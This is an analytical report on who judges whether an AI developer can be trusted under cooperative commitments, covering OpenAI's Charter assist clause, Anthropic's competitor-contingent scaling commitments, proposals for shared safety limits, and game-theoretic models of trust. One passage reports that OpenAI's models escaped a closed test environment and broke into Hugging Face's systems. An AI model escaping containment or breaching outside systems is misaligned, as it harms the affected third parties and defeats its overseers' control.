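# Who judges whether an AI developer can be trusted with a cooperative commitment, and by what criteria

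## The promise to help a safer rival, and what it leaves undecided

A cooperative commitment is a promise by one AI developer to help, match, wait for or stop competing with another. The best-known example is in the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles published in 2018 by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In one sentence, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project is trustworthy and is about to reach a decisive level of AI first. Insiders and critics have called this sentence "merge-and-assist" and "stop-and-assist"; "assist clause" is the shorter name used here.

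A developer can keep such a promise only after somebody decides that the rival is trustworthy enough to deserve the help. In this report, that decision is the verdict, and whoever makes it is the judge. OpenAI did not appoint a judge, and in September 2026 campaigners were still asking the company how it would carry out the promise.

### The ideas behind the promise

The decisive level is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers define the term in many ways, and OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Applying that definition takes judgment. Someone must decide which kinds of work count, how much weight each gets, and how to measure who did the job better, so two people who agree on every test score could still disagree about whether a system is AGI.

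Few organisations could plausibly build it. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level in the world, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded. Training these models costs so much that the group stays small, and the companies watch one another closely.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend for it, and to keep doing so as it becomes more capable than the people checking it. Nobody has a method that does this reliably. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, the models included agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another,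 and OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible.

Finding faults like these before release takes time, which can put a developer behind in a race. Suppose two developers each need three months of testing to catch the worst faults in a new model. If only one tests, it falls three months behind. Each may therefore skip testing, even though both would prefer that both test. Stronger suspicion of the rival increases the temptation, because a developer convinced that the other is reckless can tell itself that winning quickly is the safe course.

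A promise to yield is meant to ease this problem. A laggard that has promised to help the leader has no reason to cut corners to catch up, and a leader that believes the promise can take the three months. But a leader that can't tell whether the laggard will find it trustworthy enough to help has to plan as though the race were still on, so uncertainty about that judgment weakens the promise long before anyone tries to invoke it.

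### The clause, phrase by phrase

OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left too little time for safety. It promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before ...", it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of what might trigger the commitment.

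People in the field usually describe models as aligned, but OpenAI's Charter applies "value-aligned" to a project, which is a group of people with a budget, managers and perhaps shareholders. A company could train a well-behaved model and still have owners who mean to use it to gather power. The Charter does not define the term for organisations or specify whose values count. A judge might borrow from its other principles, which commit OpenAI to broad benefit and to avoiding undue concentration of power, but the wording does not require this.

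OpenAI's clause doesn't specify how "safety-conscious" a rival must be, and it doesn't require the rival to be safer than OpenAI, though people tend to retell it as a promise to help a safer rival. A rival with weaker precautions than OpenAI's could therefore qualify if the judge found it safety-conscious enough, while one far more careful than OpenAI could still fall short of a demanding judge's standard.

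The clause's wording on timing can be read in two ways. It could require that the rival be likely to build AGI before OpenAI does, or that the rival have come close to building AGI before OpenAI came close. Suppose that last spring OpenAI reached even odds of building AGI within two years, a rival reached the same odds in the autumn, and the rival has since overtaken OpenAI. The clause would then apply only under the first reading.

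The sample trigger is less firm than its numbers make it look. OpenAI described it only as what a "typical" condition "might be", so meeting or missing it does not settle whether the promise applies. "Success" is also ambiguous. If a rival has a 70 per cent chance of building AGI within two years but only a 40 per cent chance of building it safely, the trigger is met if success means building AGI and missed if it means building AGI safely. There is no accepted method for estimating either probability, and forecasters with the same evidence routinely differ by years.

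The clause does not specify what OpenAI would have to do once it applied. To "stop competing" could mean halting the training of new frontier models while continuing to sell existing ones, or it could mean leaving the market. The difference was small for a research laboratory in 2018. By October 2025, OpenAI was worth around $500 billion, including its nonprofit parent's 26 per cent stake of about $130 billion, and most of that value depended on its continuing to compete. To "start assisting" could likewise mean lending researchers, handing over computing power, sharing unpublished methods or merging with the rival.

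The "case-by-case agreements" were supposed to fill these gaps, but the rival would have to agree to them. It might refuse the help, or distrust an offer that brings a competitor's engineers into its offices. OpenAI also left the bargaining until late. If the parties start negotiating only when the trigger is met, they have perhaps two years to settle terms that nobody has drafted.

OpenAI is by default the judge of whether a rival qualifies, since "we commit" and "we will work out specifics" both refer to OpenAI. It would lose its business by deciding in the rival's favour. The clause contains no criteria for the decision and no right to inspect the rival, whose safety testing and internal disputes are mostly confidential. OpenAI set no date or event at which it must consider the question, and it gave no one, including the rival, its own staff and the public, a way to object if it answers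 wrongly or never answers.

### From a laboratory's pledge to a disputed policy

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who has tracked the wording of OpenAI's documents over time, dates the Charter's first publication to April 2018. OpenAI was then a nonprofit laboratory, and the clause fitted its leaders' account of its purpose. Its president, Greg Brockman, once said, "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI"; the aim was for AGI to go well, whoever built it. Not For Private Gain quoted his remark in an open letter of April 2025.

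The pledge was tested the following year, when Microsoft was about to invest in OpenAI. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the dispute in The New Yorker in April 2026, in passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *OpenAI #16*. Before the deal, Dario Amodei, then one of OpenAI's senior researchers, gave its chief executive, Sam Altman, a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the merge-and-assist clause at the top. Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that someone had added a provision giving Microsoft the power to block any merger by OpenAI. Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud to him and made a colleague confirm it. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled. Altman does not remember the exchange. Amodei left in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic.

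The story needs some care. It leans on the recollection of a man who now runs a competitor, though he pointed to a written provision that others could read. His eighty per cent is also a harsh reckoning. A veto on mergers closes off the most complete form of assistance, but OpenAI could still have stopped competing, or lent people and computers, without merging with anyone. What the episode does establish, if the account is right, is that within little more than a year of the promise an investor could forbid one of the main ways of keeping it. (The same partnership contained a separate "AGI clause", under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison records that it appeared to end on 27 April 2026. It had nothing to do with rivals.)

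*What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm, which gave the mission and the Charter's principles "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI's restructuring plan of December 2024 did not mention the Charter. In August 2025 Encode AI, an advocacy group, publicised an open letter in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, nine former members of OpenAI's team and many others asked the company seven questions, including one about its commitment to the Charter.

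According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, required the new for-profit company that October to adopt the Charter, including the assist clause, as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". It is less clear whether anyone can enforce the clause, because it was not added to the company's certificate of incorporation, which the campaign believes is necessary to make it legally binding.

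The settlement also complicated the question of who inside OpenAI would be the judge. Directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, but they may weigh shareholders' interests on other business. Giving way to a rival is plainly both a safety decision and a commercial one, and Not For Private Gain pointed out a year later that OpenAI has not publicly described how far "safety and security" extends. If the directors treat the decision as commercial, they can count the cost to shareholders as a reason against giving way.

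On 26 April 2026, six months after its restructuring, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) under its chief executive's name. It lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It contains neither the assist clause nor any reference to the Charter. In the closest passage, under resilience, Altman expects that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

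That passage is weaker than the 2018 wording but also broader. Altman described an expectation, whereas the Charter contains a commitment, and in his version OpenAI gives up nothing to anyone. But he set no conditions on the partners, not even that they be value-aligned or safety-conscious, so OpenAI could begin this kind of cooperation without first judging a rival's character. It would still have to judge whether the problems had been "sufficiently solved".

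Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concluded from the omission that the company would no longer step aside. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described a broader shift from long-term risk and AGI towards current economic and political questions. Desmarais's conclusion goes further than the evidence supports, because omitting a promise from a new document does not withdraw it. But Altman also pledged in the new document to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change, and he did not explain whether this promise still held.

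OpenAI now had two sets of principles. On 24 June 2026 its website still carried the Charter, with the clause intact, but three weeks earlier OpenAI (2026) had said in a policy agenda that the five new principles guide its work. In September Not For Private Gain asked the company to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it still held to the clause, and to describe how it had prepared to carry it out. Outsiders still treated the Charter as current. In November *Public Good or Private Gain?*, by the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque (2026), opened with the Charter's line about a fiduciary duty to humanity as OpenAI's stated purpose, though she had last consulted the page in October 2025.

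OpenAI's tone about competition had meanwhile changed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that from a commercial perspective competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they also asked AI laboratories to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The laboratories would all stay in the race under such an agreement, whereas the assist clause is a promise to leave it.

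### Had the clause already been triggered?

In spring 2026 an essayist argued that OpenAI, by its own rules, should already have left. The outline in daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, a summary on a news site for programmers, rests on Altman's forecasts and on public rankings of AI models. Applied to Anthropic and written out in full, the argument needs five steps:

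1. OpenAI promised to yield to a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and gave better-than-even odds within two years as a typical sign.
2. Altman's own predictions now put AGI roughly two years away.
3. OpenAI's flagship models trail those of Anthropic and Google on the leaderboards.
4. Anthropic is value-aligned and safety-conscious.
5. Therefore OpenAI should stop competing with Anthropic and start assisting it.

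The promise, Altman's forecasts and the leaderboard positions are all on public record, but neither the forecasts nor the positions are quite the facts the clause requires.

A forecast of when AGI will arrive does not show which company is closest to building it. If "roughly two years away" is Altman's midpoint, he gives even odds that *somebody* builds AGI in that time. The chance that Anthropic does so cannot be higher, and it is lower if another company might succeed while Anthropic fails. Anthropic's odds are therefore one half at most, while the sample trigger requires more than half. A bolder forecast could lift that limit, and the trigger is only an example, but the forecast would still not single out Anthropic. The same problem applies to a remark by Farrow and Marantz in the New Yorker. They observed that when Altman wrote in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", this was arguably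 the moment at which, under the Charter, OpenAI might stop competing. Altman's statement concerns how near AGI is and leaves open who is nearest to building it.

Leaderboards partly help with that second question. They rank models by test scores or users' preferences, whereas OpenAI defined AGI by economically valuable work. They also leave out unreleased models. According to Not For Private Gain, in August 2026 OpenAI had reached a preliminary finding that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities, when no public ranking could include it. Even if the rankings did settle the order, Google's models were also ahead of OpenAI's, and the clause refers to "a" project without giving a rule for choosing between two.

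Better data and an agreed definition of AGI could narrow all of these disputes. But deciding whether Anthropic is value-aligned and safety-conscious also requires someone to set a standard and apply it to the facts, and OpenAI gave nobody that job. Anthropic's reputation for caution is not a substitute, especially because the company has made some of its safety promises depend on what its rivals do.

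Two judges could reach very different conclusions about the same developer. In February 2026, as Desmarais recounts, Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unfettered access to its AI for military use. A sympathetic judge could take the refusal as strong evidence of sound values, since it put government business at risk. The administration instead labelled the company a supply chain risk. Under the clause as OpenAI wrote it, the choice between these views would fall to OpenAI, which signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February.

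## Commitments that depend on what competitors do

OpenAI's assist clause is the most demanding of several kinds of promise that AI developers have made, or have asked one another to make. They can be ordered by how much the promisor gives up, starting with the most:

- To assist a rival, a developer leaves the race and hands over staff, computers or methods, as OpenAI promised in 2018.
- To wait, it stays in business but delays its own models, and so spends some or all of its lead.
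- To match, it pays for safeguards as good as a rival's, and delays only if they aren't ready.
- To share, it gives away knowledge that might help a rival, such as safety research. In November 2025 OpenAI called on frontier developers to do this and to agree on common safety principles.
- To lower its own safeguards because a rival has none, a developer gives up nothing. This is an exception to a safety promise, but the developer still has to reach a verdict on the rival before using it.

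Each of these commitments requires a different judgment about the rival. Before handing over its computers, a developer would want to know what the rival's leaders intend to do with AGI, which nobody can infer from a list of safeguards. To match a rival's safeguards, it needs to know only what they are and how well they work. To lower its own safeguards, it has to conclude that the rival is not careful enough.

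A competitor-contingent commitment is a safety promise whose force depends on what rival developers do. The phrase comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. Anthropic makes three such commitments in Appendix A.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic first published the policy in September 2023. Until February 2026, it promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, by its own account regardless of what other developers did. The February rewrite separated the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Appendix A describes when Anthropic will hold itself to something like the stricter measures. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest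 version on a page updated on 2 December.

Two of the three scenarios concern only "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It also qualifies if AI progress has at least doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years used to. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9, so a year at double speed would multiply it by about 81.

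The July revision narrowed the speed test. The test would not be met if AI tools sped up research enormously but another obstacle, such as a shortage of chips, held overall progress steady. Anthropic could then have models that were transforming its own research and still would not have to delay under either of the two scenarios that require it, unless those models could also replace its staff.

The scenario called "Anthropic in the lead" applies when Anthropic has developed such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The argument would have to cover theft or misuse of the model by attackers backed by a leading state, malicious employees with the highest level of access, and the chance that the model has acquired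 dangerous goals. The requirements would likely include internal controls that even Anthropic's chief executive could not easily get around.

The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Starting the delay takes clear evidence about every competitor's unreleased work, but a credible rumour that a rival had caught up might be enough to end it. There is a reason to make ending it easier. Delaying improves safety less if a careless rival is about to release an equally powerful model anyway, though the duty ends whether or not the rival is careless.

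The scenario for competitors with strong safety measures is the closest to a matching promise. It applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors who have developed a highly capable frontier model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then meet or exceed their overall level of protection, as far as it can judge that level, and delay its own highly capable models until it does. The scenario has no separate exit clause, but the duty ends if Anthropic no longer has that evidence, for instance because a careless newcomer is close to developing a highly capable model.

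"General upleveling" requires less and could apply to today's models. If Anthropic has strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and could adopt something as good at comparable or lower cost, it must make a significant effort to do so, but it need not delay anything in the meantime. The cost condition can release Anthropic from this requirement. For example, a rival that owns its data centres might be able to isolate its most sensitive computers cheaply, while Anthropic would have to renegotiate with the companies it rents from. Anthropic could then fairly conclude that the improvement would cost it more, and decline.

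These scenarios leave a large gap. If a rival is close behind and Anthropic can't establish that the rival is safe, Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and lacks the evidence that would oblige it to match. This is also when the temptation to skip testing is strongest. Anthropic would still have to publish a risk report. If it justified going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models already posed similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would both have to approve. Since April the policy has also included a reminder that Anthropic may pause in cases the appendix does not cover. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company held back the general release of new advanced models in November.

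Anthropic admits in the appendix that "in many cases" it "will not have enough information" to determine whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgement. Two of the conditions depend on how near rivals are to a breakthrough and how well their internal controls work, and rivals guard this information closely. Anthropic hopes that other developers will "invest in legible demonstrations" of their safety, but it cannot require them to.

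Anthropic is the judge in all three scenarios. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how it should affect development and deployment. The officer also settles questions about how to interpret the policy. Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic must obtain an external review when a risk report covers highly capable models and its public version omits significant information, and the reviewers may publish their disagreements. Each year a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. A competitor that believed it had met the standard would have no way to make Anthropic consider the question.

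Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The announcement alone doesn't show that any of the three scenarios applied, because the policy has many other parts.

### One opaque rival

A simple case shows the weakness of the matching scenario. Suppose Anthropic has three rivals, Alder, Birch and Cedar, and all four companies expect to have highly capable models within months. Alder and Birch each publish their full safety argument and let outside experts attack it. Cedar publishes only product announcements.

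If Cedar is reckless, Anthropic has no duty to match anyone, because one of the relevant competitors can't make a strong argument for its safety. If Cedar is as careful as Alder but keeps its methods secret, the result is the same, because Anthropic lacks strong evidence of that care. The duty to match Alder and Birch would apply only if Anthropic could establish that Cedar was far from building such a model, because Cedar would then no longer be a relevant competitor.

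Anthropic might not know whether Cedar is three months or three years away, and then it couldn't tell whether Cedar is one of the competitors it has to assess. On a strict reading of the commitment, Anthropic lacks strong evidence about "all" of them, so the duty does not arise. On a looser reading, it could use its best judgement and leave Cedar out. Anthropic's wording allows either reading, and Anthropic would choose between them.

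The difficulty grows with the number of rivals. If each rival has an independent 80 per cent chance of giving Anthropic strong evidence of its safety, the chance that all of them do so is about 51 per cent with three rivals (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and about 33 per cent with five. Real chances would not be independent, because developers copy one another's disclosure habits, but getting this evidence from every rival would still be harder than getting it from one.

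Openness has been a burden to Alder and Birch, and they have received little from Anthropic in return. Upleveling still covers them, so Anthropic would have to try to copy Alder's better safeguards if they were affordable, but it could keep training while it tried. If Cedar is hiding careful practices, it has a reason to disclose them, since doing so could oblige Anthropic to slow down, but it has nothing to gain from disclosing reckless ones.

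Even if Cedar did open up, Anthropic would have to decide what counts as matching its competitors. Alder might have the best protection against theft and Birch the best monitoring of its models. Anthropic promises to equal these competitors' "overall" posture, which could mean the best competitor's, the average, or a total in which strong monitoring makes up for weak security.

### Permission to do less

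OpenAI has a clause that works in the opposite direction. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities it tracks in its models and what safeguards they need. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the release, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

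Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop only 60. A determined attacker will use the rival's model, so OpenAI might argue that relaxing its own filters to stop 90 would make little difference while sparing many legitimate biologists from refusals. The argument weakens once attackers try both models, or once the rival repairs its filters, which would leave OpenAI's as the weaker ones until it restored them.

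The two companies' clauses place the burden of proof differently, which matters when a company can't find out how Cedar protects its model. OpenAI must then keep its own safeguards, because it can't rigorously confirm that Cedar's are missing, while Anthropic's extra duty to match doesn't take effect. This does not make OpenAI's framework stricter overall, since the two companies start from different baselines.

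It is uncertain whether OpenAI's 2025 clause still applies, because the company announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, gives early guidelines for the structured safety arguments that the company now thinks developers should have to prepare before continuing major training runs. It says OpenAI is still "working on a framework" to codify them, so it doesn't settle the question.

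Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set a looser condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry collectively, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not require itself to confirm the facts about a rival or to keep a higher standard than the rival's.

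### Are these promises escape clauses?

The objection to all such conditions is that they let a developer sound committed while remaining free to do as it likes. Anthropic decides whether its scenarios apply, though it expects that it will often lack the evidence to tell, and its board can rewrite the policy after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. A promise with these features may never require the company to do anything it would not have done anyway.

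Anthropic (2026) justified the February rewrite by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Some of the safeguards implied by its older policy may also be impossible for a single company to implement. RAND, an American research organisation, had concluded that defending against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

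Anthropic had also found it hard to tell whether its models had reached its old triggers. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic says it could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet easily, but chose to admit the problem instead.

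This is a serious defence of making some promises conditional. It gives Anthropic a reason not to stop while a reckless competitor carries on, although Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". But it does not explain why doubt about a competitor should have the same effect as proof of recklessness. Anthropic could have promised to follow its industry recommendations unless it had strong evidence that a rival was going ahead without them. It would then still have to follow them if it could not tell what Cedar was doing. The drawback is that a reckless and secretive Cedar could pull ahead while Anthropic waited for proof. Anthropic evidently prefers the risk of setting the recommendations aside when Cedar is in fact following them.

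Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy at Anthropic, defended it in a personal post on the discussion site LessWrong in February 2026. He argued that the old policy had never been as binding as it looked, because Anthropic could always revise it and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing even if other developers did not. He also thought some of the old requirements had distorted its safety work.

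The earlier text supports his account of the history. In a footnote to the October 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. By showing that the promise was always conditional, he answers the charge that Anthropic broke an unconditional one, but he doesn't address critics who object to the conditions themselves.

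A better defence of conditional promises is that they can change what rivals do. Suppose two developers each choose between care and haste. If both take care, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one does, it gets 0 and the hasty one gets 3. If both hurry, each gets 2. If a developer thinks its rival will take care with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 4*p* from care and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from haste. Care is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds.

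The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the promise can achieve. A developer that announces "I will be careful if you can show me that you are" gives its rival a reason to produce evidence, and good evidence can raise *p* above the threshold. Without it, both may hurry without breaking their word. But evidence isn't always enough. If racing past a careful rival were worth 5 instead of 3, hurrying would be the better choice whatever the value of *p*, and the developers would need an enforceable agreement.

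Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also relies on a mechanism that doesn't require judging whether anyone can be trusted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls the general strategy a "race to the top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the recruiting tactic but doubts the strategy, because Anthropic's example also draws others into the race for superintelligence, and he considers even its best practices badly inadequate. His criticism applies to upleveling too, since a promise to copy the industry's best safeguard offers no more protection than that safeguard does.

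### Calls for a mutual promise

During 2026, many people inside the companies concluded that separate promises from each company would not be enough. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

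The letter is a request to a government, and the signers did not promise to do anything themselves. They did not propose who should operate the tools, decide when to use them, or check that a company had slowed down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

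Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. His plan had three steps: evaluators working inside the companies, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, but the other two steps depend on governments. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may have good reasons to want everyone to slow down, but a slowdown could also preserve its lead, so its rivals have reason to want someone else to set the pace.

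OpenAI's proposals concentrated on common standards. On 21 September it recommended that the world's AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test models, help set standards through a centre in the US Commerce Department. Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that OpenAI also wanted shared measures for classifying incidents, and common ways to track, report and respond to alignment problems, both in testing and after release. The institutes could help write the rules, but checking that a developer obeys them is a separate task that requires access to models and records the developer may not want to share.

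Pachocki, who had called for "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence, wanted shared standards to cover the decision to stop development. OpenAI cited his warning in arguing that work inside individual laboratories would not be enough and that developers needed shared standards for when to slow or stop. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that in November Pachocki urged rival laboratories to adopt a common measure of capability and common safety limits, and warned that AI-driven research could bring rapid breakthroughs in training as early as 2027. A shared threshold would remove one weakness of Appendix A, under which each developer decides for itself whether its models have crossed the line.

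He chose perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. If that probability was always one in four, the perplexity is 4, and if it was always one in two, the perplexity is 2, so a lower score is better. When the probabilities vary, the score is one divided by their geometric mean. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute once everyone has agreed on the text. Constantin reports that Pachocki published OpenAI's scores with the proposal.

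A model that has seen the agreed text in training will score too well, so somebody has to keep the text secret and test each company's unreleased models on it. The developers would also have to score the text in the same units, because their models divide words into pieces differently. And a company could train a model to work for days as a software agent without making it much better at predicting text, so a dangerous new ability might not change the score.

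On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed agreed limits on superintelligence that could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. They said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Their argument for common rules resembles Anthropic's argument for conditional ones, which is that cautious laboratories would otherwise fall behind. They added that OpenAI's own pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

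The commentator Stephen Downes read OpenAI's post as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is fair to OpenAI's version of a threshold, which doesn't specify a number, but too harsh on the idea of a threshold in general. Constantin pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories followed the rules, or what would happen to one that didn't. Perplexity could show that a model had reached a threshold, but someone would still have to decide whether its developer's safeguards were sufficient. If each developer makes that decision about itself, its rivals will again have to guess whether it really stopped.

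## What it takes to trust a competitor

A developer that has to guess whether a rival has stopped is deciding how far to trust it. Trust here means a belief, held with more or less confidence, about how someone else will act. The rival is trustworthy if it would actually act that way. It has an incentive to keep its commitment if it would gain by keeping it or lose by breaking it.

Suppose Birch, an AI developer, promises to hold back a model until testing is finished. Its competitor Alder could be wrong to believe the promise or wrong to doubt it. Birch may also keep its word only because its largest customer insists on the tests. Alder can then rely on Birch while the customer stays, but it has learned little about what Birch would do if the customer left.

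A good incentive may be all that Alder needs for a promise to match one safeguard. Assisting a rival is different, because success could remove the incentive. A company that has built AGI with OpenAI's help may no longer need OpenAI or worry much about its reputation with customers. Whoever judges that company has to consider how it would behave once it no longer had an incentive to behave well.

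### Five conditions for cooperation

Three researchers then at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed when competing AI companies can be expected to take care. In their model a company cooperates if it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in making its systems safe, secure and beneficial, and defects if it does not. Companies that cooperate in this way can still compete on everything else. Five factors make cooperation more likely:

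- **High trust:** each company is more confident that the other will cooperate.
- **Shared upside:** a company expects to gain more if both are careful.
- **Low exposure:** a careful company loses less if its rival turns out to be careless.
- **Low advantage:** a careless company gains less from a rival's care.
- **Shared downside:** a company expects to do worse if both are careless.

The earlier example of care and haste contains all five factors. Trust is the probability *p*, which had to be above two thirds, and the other four are the payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 2, in the order listed.

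Now suppose a government fines hasty developers, which lowers the two payoffs for haste from 3 and 2 to 2 and 1. Care is still worth 4*p*, but haste is now worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so care is the better choice when *p* is above one third. The developers need less trust because the fine gives them a better incentive, even though they are no more honest than before.

Trust and incentives also reinforce each other. Birch knows that Alder faces the same fine, so it has more reason to expect care from Alder, even if Alder has published nothing new. That gives Birch more reason to be careful too, and Alder can work this out. But if Alder visibly loses confidence in Birch, Birch should expect less care from Alder and lose confidence in return. One misread incident could start such a decline, though Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness can keep an error from starting one.

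Cooperation is easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because each has future cooperation to lose. But very rapid AI progress could make the race more like a single game, with no later rounds in which to punish a company that cheats. OpenAI's assist clause would apply close to AGI, when there may be few rounds left.

The model treats carelessness as a decision, an acknowledged simplification. A company can also spend too little on safety because it doesn't foresee the consequences. Rivals who judge its intentions correctly could therefore still be wrong to rely on it.

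### How sure a developer has to be

The confidence a developer needs depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose that cooperating with a trustworthy rival leaves it better off by *G* than not cooperating would, and that cooperating with an untrustworthy one leaves it worse off by *L*. If the rival is trustworthy with probability *p*, the expected benefit of cooperating is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is positive only if

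*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

With *G* = 1 and *L* = 4, the bar is 4/5, or 0.8. These numbers are illustrations, as are all the probabilities and payoffs in the next few paragraphs, because nobody has measured the real ones. (The care-and-haste example fits the same formula. Before the fine, *G* was 4 − 3 = 1 and *L* was 2 − 0 = 2, so the bar was two thirds.)

The bar depends only on the ratio of *L* to *G*, which is much higher for assisting a rival than for matching its safeguards. A developer that matches an untrustworthy rival loses money and perhaps some weeks, but its safeguards still protect people from its own models. If *L* and *G* are both 1 in this case, the bar is 0.5. Assisting a trustworthy rival might achieve more, since it could end the race. But a developer that assists the wrong company hands over researchers, computers or methods that it may never get back, and can no longer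 restrain that company by competing with it. If *G* is 3 and *L* is 57, the bar is 0.95.

This may exaggerate the loss, because *L* should include only the harm that assistance adds. If an untrustworthy rival is about to build AGI anyway, refusing to help it doesn't remove the danger, and racing against it may leave even less time for safety. Counting only the added harm could considerably lower the level of trust required. A developer could lower it further by helping in stages, starting with safety researchers and handing over computing power only after the rival had kept its side of the agreement. OpenAI's "case-by-case agreements" would allow this.

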